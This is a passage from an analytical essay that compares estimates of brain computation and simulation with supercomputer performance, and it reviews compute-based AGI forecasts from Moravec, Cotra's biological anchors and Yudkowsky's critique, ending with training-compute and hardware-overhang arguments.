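Storing the network is easier than reading it fast enough. If a program updates every synapse at each of level 4's thousand steps per second, it has to read 8,000 terabytes a thousand times a second. LineShine's fast memory can deliver about 181,000 terabytes a second, so one simulated second would take at least 44 seconds. HPCG gives nearly the same shortfall, which makes sense because memory traffic limits both. This calculation underestimates the time, because LineShine's fast memory holds only about 1,450 terabytes and the rest of the network would have to sit in slower, ordinary memory.

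An event-driven program can avoid this problem. With 10^15 synapses, each receiving at most one spike a second, and eight bytes read per spike, it needs to read about 8,000 terabytes a second, or 4% of what the fast memory can supply. Processors fetch memory in chunks larger than eight bytes, so scattered reads use up much of the remaining capacity, but memory speed alone doesn't rule out running such a program in real time. The network might still prevent it. When Feng and colleagues spread a half-size brain over 18,432 nodes, efficiency fell to 71% because the processors had too little computing to do while messages were in transit.

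### Counting links

AI Impacts compares communication in brains and computers by traversed edges per second, or TEPS. The Graph500 benchmark measures this by timing a search that spreads outwards through a huge random network, link by link. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats each synapse as a link and each spike arriving there as one traversal:

1.8–3.2×10^14 synapses × 0.1–2 spikes per second = 0.18–6.4×10^14 TEPS, or 18 to 640 trillion.

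This measure helps because researchers can count spikes, whereas nobody knows what counts as one operation in a brain. When AI Impacts made the estimate, the record was 23 trillion TEPS, just inside the estimated range for the brain. Fugaku later reached 204 trillion. In November 2025 NVIDIA took first place with 410 trillion, using 8,192 of its H100 chips in a commercial data centre in Dallas. That is 23 times the bottom of the range and 64% of the top.

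On this measure, computers look much closer to a brain than on HPCG, at least for spiking models, but the test is easier than a simulation. NVIDIA's network had 35 trillion links, between a ninth and a fifth of AI Impacts' count of synapses. A search also only has to find each link, while a simulation must deliver every spike after the right delay and update the receiving neuron. AI Impacts treats the figure as a lower bound for simulating a brain at the level of connections and firing, since it leaves out communication inside neurons. On the other hand, real brains may have more short links than a random network, and computers can follow short links more easily.

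### The simulations so far

Researchers have been running very large brain simulations for two decades, but they have been more interested in size than speed. The largest by number of synapses was in 2005, when the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons on a cluster of 27 processors. It took 50 days to simulate one second of activity.

| Year | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Model | Slowdown against real time |
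|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Cluster of 27 processors | 100 billion | 10^15 | Connections generated when needed | 4.2 million |
| 2006 | IBM Blue Gene | 22 million | 11 billion | Six electrical compartments per neuron | 5,942 |
| 2007 | IBM Blue Gene, 4,096 processors | 8 million | 50 billion | Simple spiking neurons with a learning rule | 10 |
| 2013 | K computer | 1.8 billion | 10 trillion | Cortical network without spatial layout | About 2,400 |
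| 2024 | 14,012 graphics chips | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Human-scale "Digital Brain" | – |
| 2025 | Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | Mouse cortex with biophysically detailed neurons | – |
| 2026 | LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Simple spiking neurons with fixed random synapses | – |

The 2006 run modelled one second of activity in the equivalent of 16 square centimetres of cortex, which took 5,942 seconds on a machine rated at 11.5 teraflops (1.15×10^13 FLOP/s). That comes to about six million rated operations per synapse for each simulated second. A network of 10^15 synapses that needed the same number of operations per synapse would require 6×10^21 FLOP/s to run in real time, which is close to the Roadmap's 10^22 for level 5.

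The K computer run matches the Roadmap's estimates less closely. *CORTEX* (2024), which describes another brain simulator, gives the K run's size as 1.8 billion neurons and ten trillion synapses. Simulating one second of activity took about 40 minutes, which at K's Linpack speed is 2.5 million operations per synapse per simulated second. The Roadmap's printed total for level 4 works out to 1,000. Much of that gap is probably because the run was meant to fit the biggest possible network into the machine. Sandberg and Bostrom had already noticed that researchers choose models to fill the available computer and will accept long waits for a few seconds of data. The 2007 run, which was much smaller and tuned for speed, was only ten times slower than real time.

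The team used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes to simulate nine million neurons in detail. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, nearly 1,800 times as many.

Feng and colleagues simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up their inputs, lose charge over time and fire at a threshold. The network fired steadily under one set of conditions and in irregular clusters under another, meant to represent epilepsy. As evidence, they show the firing of 5,638 neurons from four small blocks of cortex. They don't compare this firing with recordings of the same cells in a person, and they acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and functional brain scans. Their main runs took around 2,900 seconds of computing, but they don't state how much brain activity that covered, so the slowdown is unknown.

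### What nobody has measured

More speed would not have made the LineShine network into a working brain, let alone a particular person's. Its anatomy comes from magnetic resonance imaging, which divides the cortex into 18,432 blocks. One kind of scan shows how much grey matter each block contains, which sets its share of the neurons. Another gives rough odds that one block connects to another. With 16 billion neurons in the cortex, each block holds about 870,000 on average, and the scans can't show which individual neurons connect, so the program draws the connections at random, along with their strengths and delays. The synapses also never change, because Feng and colleagues judged the evidence on learning too limited to set the parameters for it across a whole brain.

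Random wiring also makes the computing easier, because CerebroSim can regenerate a neuron's synapses from a formula each time the neuron fires instead of storing them, as Izhikevich did in 2005. In a test on 144 nodes, this and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. Regenerating synapses works only while they are random and fixed. A copy of a real brain would have to store what that brain had learned, so it would probably need more memory than the LineShine run used.

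Brain mapping is far behind computing. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The same year, a team from Harvard and Google published a map of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, roughly a millionth of the brain. Even a complete map would leave gaps, since a picture of a synapse doesn't directly give its strength or show how it changes with use. For example, biologists have had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, and any laptop can simulate its 302 neurons, yet for decades afterwards no model built from the diagram reproduced everything the worm does. Feng and colleagues also note that no single technique yet records spikes, wiring and whole-brain activity together.

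### Matching abilities without copying cells

None of this counts directly against Moravec or Carlsmith, because neither requires a program to simulate cells. Programmers can therefore choose methods that suit the hardware. A program that mostly multiplies large dense tables of numbers can use far more of a machine's rated speed than a spiking network can, so the 1% from HPCG is the wrong discount for it. AI Impacts makes a similar allowance for communication, noting that a different architecture might have different bottlenecks.

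Some evidence suggests that models that need less computation can replace detailed ones, at least for single neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce a comparison in which Izhikevich counted the biological features that different neuron models could show. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the currents through a neuron's membrane, took 1,200 floating-point operations per simulated millisecond and showed 19 features. Izhikevich's own simplified model took 13 operations and showed 21 features. It reproduces the pattern of spikes but not the currents behind them, so it would be no use if those currents matter to the rest of the network.

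Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulation would not require anyone to understand the whole brain, only to record its parts and the rules by which they change. A programmer who wants to replace a circuit with something that needs less computation, however, has to know what the circuit does, or train a system until it does the same job. Either approach removes the need for a wiring diagram of a human brain, but someone still has to find the software, and FLOP/s estimates do not measure how hard that is.

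## What the crossing implies for arguments from compute to AGI

The need to find the software also limits a well-known argument that goes from computer speed to human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). It has four steps:

1. The brain does the equivalent of N operations per second.
2. The fastest computers reach N.
3. From then on, a lack of hardware no longer prevents human-level AI.
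4. Human-level AI therefore follows soon.

The crossing supports at most the third step, and only for people who accept a low enough N and think the program could use most of a machine's speed. The last step needs a separate forecast of when somebody will write or train that program.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, forecast hardware and software separately. He argued that AI had stagnated in the 1970s because its computers were only about as powerful as an insect's brain, and that this obstacle would soon disappear. He expected top supercomputers to reach 10^14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. Both hardware forecasts were right. His software forecast was "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles in fifteen years, or by 2012. In a 2005 postscript he noted that the top machine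 had passed 10^14 without any dramatic breakthrough in general AI, and by 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

Kurzweil didn't think fast hardware was enough either. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes his 2005 description of hardware capacity as "necessary but not sufficient", with software "even more critical". In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on management writer Tom Peters's website, he said that without the software "we'll just have very fast calculators". He expected software models of all the brain's regions only by the late 2020s, nearly twenty years after his date for the supercomputer. He also thought software improved more slowly than hardware, estimating in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while computing power per dollar doubled every year.

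### The hardware researchers could afford

Moravec's argument depended on the price of computing power. He thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available", so AI would have to wait until a brain-equivalent machine cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. He also attributed AI's slow progress to money. Computers had become much cheaper since the 1960s, but AI budgets had shrunk just as fast, so for decades researchers had only about 1 MIPS to work with.

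The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whose computer was supposed to limit progress in AI. If it was the typical researcher's, the field could speed up by firing most of its researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it was the best machine any researcher had, Moravec needed to show that no AI researcher had a fast computer between 1960 and 1990. Hanson also questioned Moravec's examples of chess and speech recognition, where progress had followed computer speed. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed limited by speed, and had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew.

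Moravec answered that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer, and that the special-purpose machines it did get were disappointing. In 1992 he tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but communication delays held it to about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 for the computer on his desk. He accepted that giving all the equipment to 1% of AI sites would put those sites about seven years ahead, but he thought the political fallout would cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that even after such a cut those sites would have more computing power than before, so by Moravec's logic progress should still speed up.

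Moravec then worked through an example in which human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS, a $100,000 computer starts at 100 MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. With 1,000 researchers, each using a $100,000 computer, AI arrives in year 20. If 125 researchers share those 1,000 computers, it could arrive in year 17, and if ten researchers share them, it could arrive in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time. Hanson replied that the model needed a formula for how successful trials depend on both people and machines. The criticism was fair, because without such a formula the model gives only the date when the hardware is ready.

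Moravec conceded that if someone gave a few researchers 100 teraops (10^14 operations per second, his estimate for the brain) overnight, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". By his account, BlueGene/L shouldn't have led to human-level AI in 2005, so the fact that it didn't is no evidence against him.

The price of computing is a better test. Nvidia's RTX 3090, a graphics card from 2020, cost a few thousand dollars at most and could perform more than 10^14 low-precision operations per second at peak, so Moravec's cheap brain-equivalent machine arrived roughly on schedule. But companies built the most capable AI of the 2020s on enormous clusters, which is closer to the concentration of computing that Hanson had asked about. Moravec had allowed for this too, writing in 1998 that "Microsoft or someone else" might give its researchers far more computing power. He expected supercomputers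 at the factory to learn from large training sets and pass the results on to robots with processors a thousand times weaker.

### Running a mind and training one

The brain estimates are all for run-time compute, the speed needed to operate a finished system. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce the system. Scott Alexander's 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors* illustrates the difference with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. A medium-sized computer could run GPT-3 but would have needed tens to hundreds of years to train it.

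The same gap appears if one treats a human life as a training run. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s a brain does about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 30. At full Linpack speed, even a program that learned as efficiently as a human would need 31 years on Roadrunner to learn as much as a 30-year-old, compared with about 10 days on Frontier and about 5 on LineShine.

Training runs soon passed this total. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, or two and a half of these lifetimes, but PaLM could not do most of what a 30-year-old can. Carlsmith's figure may be too low, or PaLM may have learned less efficiently than a child. A child also needs to learn less, because a newborn's brain already has a great deal of structure from evolution.

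### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to correct for this by forecasting training compute. She asked when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several guesses based on biology, called "anchors", for how many FLOP the training would take with 2020 algorithms. The table gives her medians and weights as Epoch AI reports them, and how long LineShine would take to do the training at full Linpack speed.

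| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight | Time on LineShine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% | 140 years |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 65% for all three horizons | 1.4 million years |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback within about 12 days | 3×10^34 | | 430 million years |
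| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback taking up to 32 years | 10^37 | | 140 billion years |
| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% | 14 million years |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 1.4×10^15 years |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. Her lifetime anchor is much higher than the 10^24 above. Epoch AI gives about 10^27 before the final adjustment, while Astral Codex Ten gives 10^24. Both count about a billion seconds, so the difference must come from the assumed speed of the brain or from an allowance for less efficient learning.

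Cotra's evolution anchor multiplies 10^16 seconds by 10^20 animals alive at any moment and by 10^5 FLOP/s per animal, roughly the computation of a nematode worm. Moravec had made a similar argument from evolution in his exchange with Hanson. He counted at most 10^18 "survival experiments" in the history of natural intelligence and concluded that engineers could find AI with a feasible amount of trial and error. Unlike Cotra, he did not estimate the computation inside each animal.

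Cotra then projected budgets, computing prices and algorithmic improvements, and estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Six years later, these dates look too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports a comparison by John Crox using Epoch's data. Cotra expected effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by gains from better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

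Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the measured gain was about 200%, or a tripling. She had relied mainly on a study of image classification, a fairly easy task on which researchers had already found many of the simple improvements. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

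GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. Growing from there at the measured rate of 10.7-fold a year, the largest training runs passed Cotra's lifetime anchor in about 2025 and are now equivalent to using 4×10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. They would reach the short-horizon anchor of 10^32 FLOP around 2029.

Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research, originally gave a median of 2043 for AGI. Crox gets 2030 with Epoch's numbers. Other forecasters have also moved to earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. His forecast is for AI that an AGI company would rather keep than all its software engineers. This doesn't confirm Crox's 2030 date, since it only compares one forecast with others.

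### Yudkowsky's objection

Some critics thought the method was mistaken, whatever numbers went into it. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues with imagined versions of Moravec and later forecasters. In his retelling, Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when supercomputers would do 10^13 operations per second. A footnote gives 2008 as the year such a machine arrived, but Japan's Earth Simulator was already well past 10^13 in 2002. Supercomputers therefore reached that speed at least eight years before the predicted date, and human-level AI still didn't appear.

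Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the available computing power. The required power falls as knowledge grows, so at some point it must meet the rising supply, but nobody can say when. Yudkowsky thinks matching the brain's computation is as uninformative about that date as matching its power consumption of about 20 watts, which nobody would use to predict AGI, because brains and AI programs use computation in such different ways.

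He argues that good enough designers should be able to build a mind with fewer operations than the brain uses, so the brain's figure is probably too high an estimate of the computation AGI needs. Most neurons can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once, whereas a computer chip can perform billions of steps a second in sequence. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one by taking the tasks in turn, but a parallel machine can't always speed up a task in which each step depends on the last.

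The comparison with watts seems too harsh. AI programs have improved fairly steadily as they have used more computation, and nobody has found that electricity helps except by powering computation. Cotra's defenders also read her anchors as a loose upper limit, reasoning that by the time a company could afford to train AGI by brute force, someone would probably have managed it by that method or a cheaper one. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knew the brute-force method would work at all, and he suspected that scaling up GPT-3's exact design would stop helping not far beyond GPT-3. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy made an argument that needed fewer assumptions. He wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that within a decade or so, AI models would for the first time be comparable in "size" to the brain.

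Yudkowsky has so far been partly right. Cotra's dates were wrong because she misjudged the growth of knowledge, one of the things he said nobody could plot. He also expected AGI sooner than she did. But according to Astral Codex Ten, the approach he thought might replace deep learning (the training of large neural networks) had not appeared by early 2026. Progress came mostly from more computation and better algorithms, as Cotra had assumed. Her anchors now look useful for showing roughly how much computation might matter, but they were a poor basis for predicting a date.

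### Explaining the delay

By late 2026 AI could do much skilled work, though unevenly. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem from 1991, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. AI gained these abilities about two decades after BlueGene/L passed Moravec's estimate, and there are three main explanations for the delay.

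One is that the brain estimates were too low. The amount of computation that language models use counts against this. A language model does about two operations per active parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Parameters are the numbers it adjusts during training, and the active ones are those it uses for a given token. GPT-3 has about 10^11 parameters and uses all of them. At five tokens a second, about as fast as a person reads, that gives:

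2 × 10^11 × 5 = 10^12 FLOP/s

This is a thousandth of Carlsmith's 10^15. The leading companies don't publish the size of their newest models, but one with ten times as many active parameters, writing 100 tokens a second, would need 2×10^14 FLOP/s. It would have to be five times larger again to reach 10^15. (The formula leaves out the extra work of looking back over a long text.)

So 10^15 FLOP/s was probably enough for the tasks that language models already do well. Nobody knows whether the freelance projects that Claude Fable 5.2 fails need more computation per second or better training. The calculation also has no bearing on the Roadmap's higher figures, because a language model doesn't copy neurons.

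Training compute explains much more of the delay. Astral Codex Ten reports that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year, not counting gains from better algorithms. Extending that rate from GPT-3 and PaLM to late 2026 gives roughly 5×10^26 FLOP, or 500 of the 30-year lifetimes above. Roadrunner would need about 15,000 years for such a run. LineShine would need seven years in 64-bit arithmetic, though AI companies train faster by using shorter numbers. Nobody could have trained a model on this scale when supercomputers first passed the brain estimates, even with a complete description of how to do it. But the total is based on today's methods, and better ones might need far less.

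The remaining explanation is that the hardware was ready and only the algorithms were missing, a situation known as a hardware overhang. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, made this claim early, in a comment on Moravec's paper. He guessed that $6,000 worth of reprogrammable chips could give a desktop computer Deep Blue's power for any task. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI already existed and the rest was "'merely' a small matter of programming".

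There was probably an overhang for models at GPT-3's level. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020, training such a model now takes about 1.4×10^20 FLOP. Roadrunner could have done that in a day and a half at full Linpack speed, or in about five months at 1% of it. The threefold rate may be too high for a model this small, since progress tends to be slower on easier tasks. If the computation needed had instead halved every 16 months, as measured on image classifiers, Roadrunner would have needed about 50 days at full speed. The main obstacle to a GPT-3-level model in 2008 therefore seems to have been missing knowledge, if researchers could have collected enough text to train it.

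Training today's leading models takes far more hardware than running them, which creates a different kind of overhang. A cluster that does 5×10^26 FLOP in 100 days runs at about 6×10^19 FLOP/s. Once training ends, the same cluster could in principle run about 290,000 copies of the hypothetical model above, each needing 2×10^14 FLOP/s. The real number would be lower, because the speed of generating text often depends more on how fast chips can read memory than on how fast they calculate. Even so, the first company to train a human-level system could probably run thousands of copies immediately.
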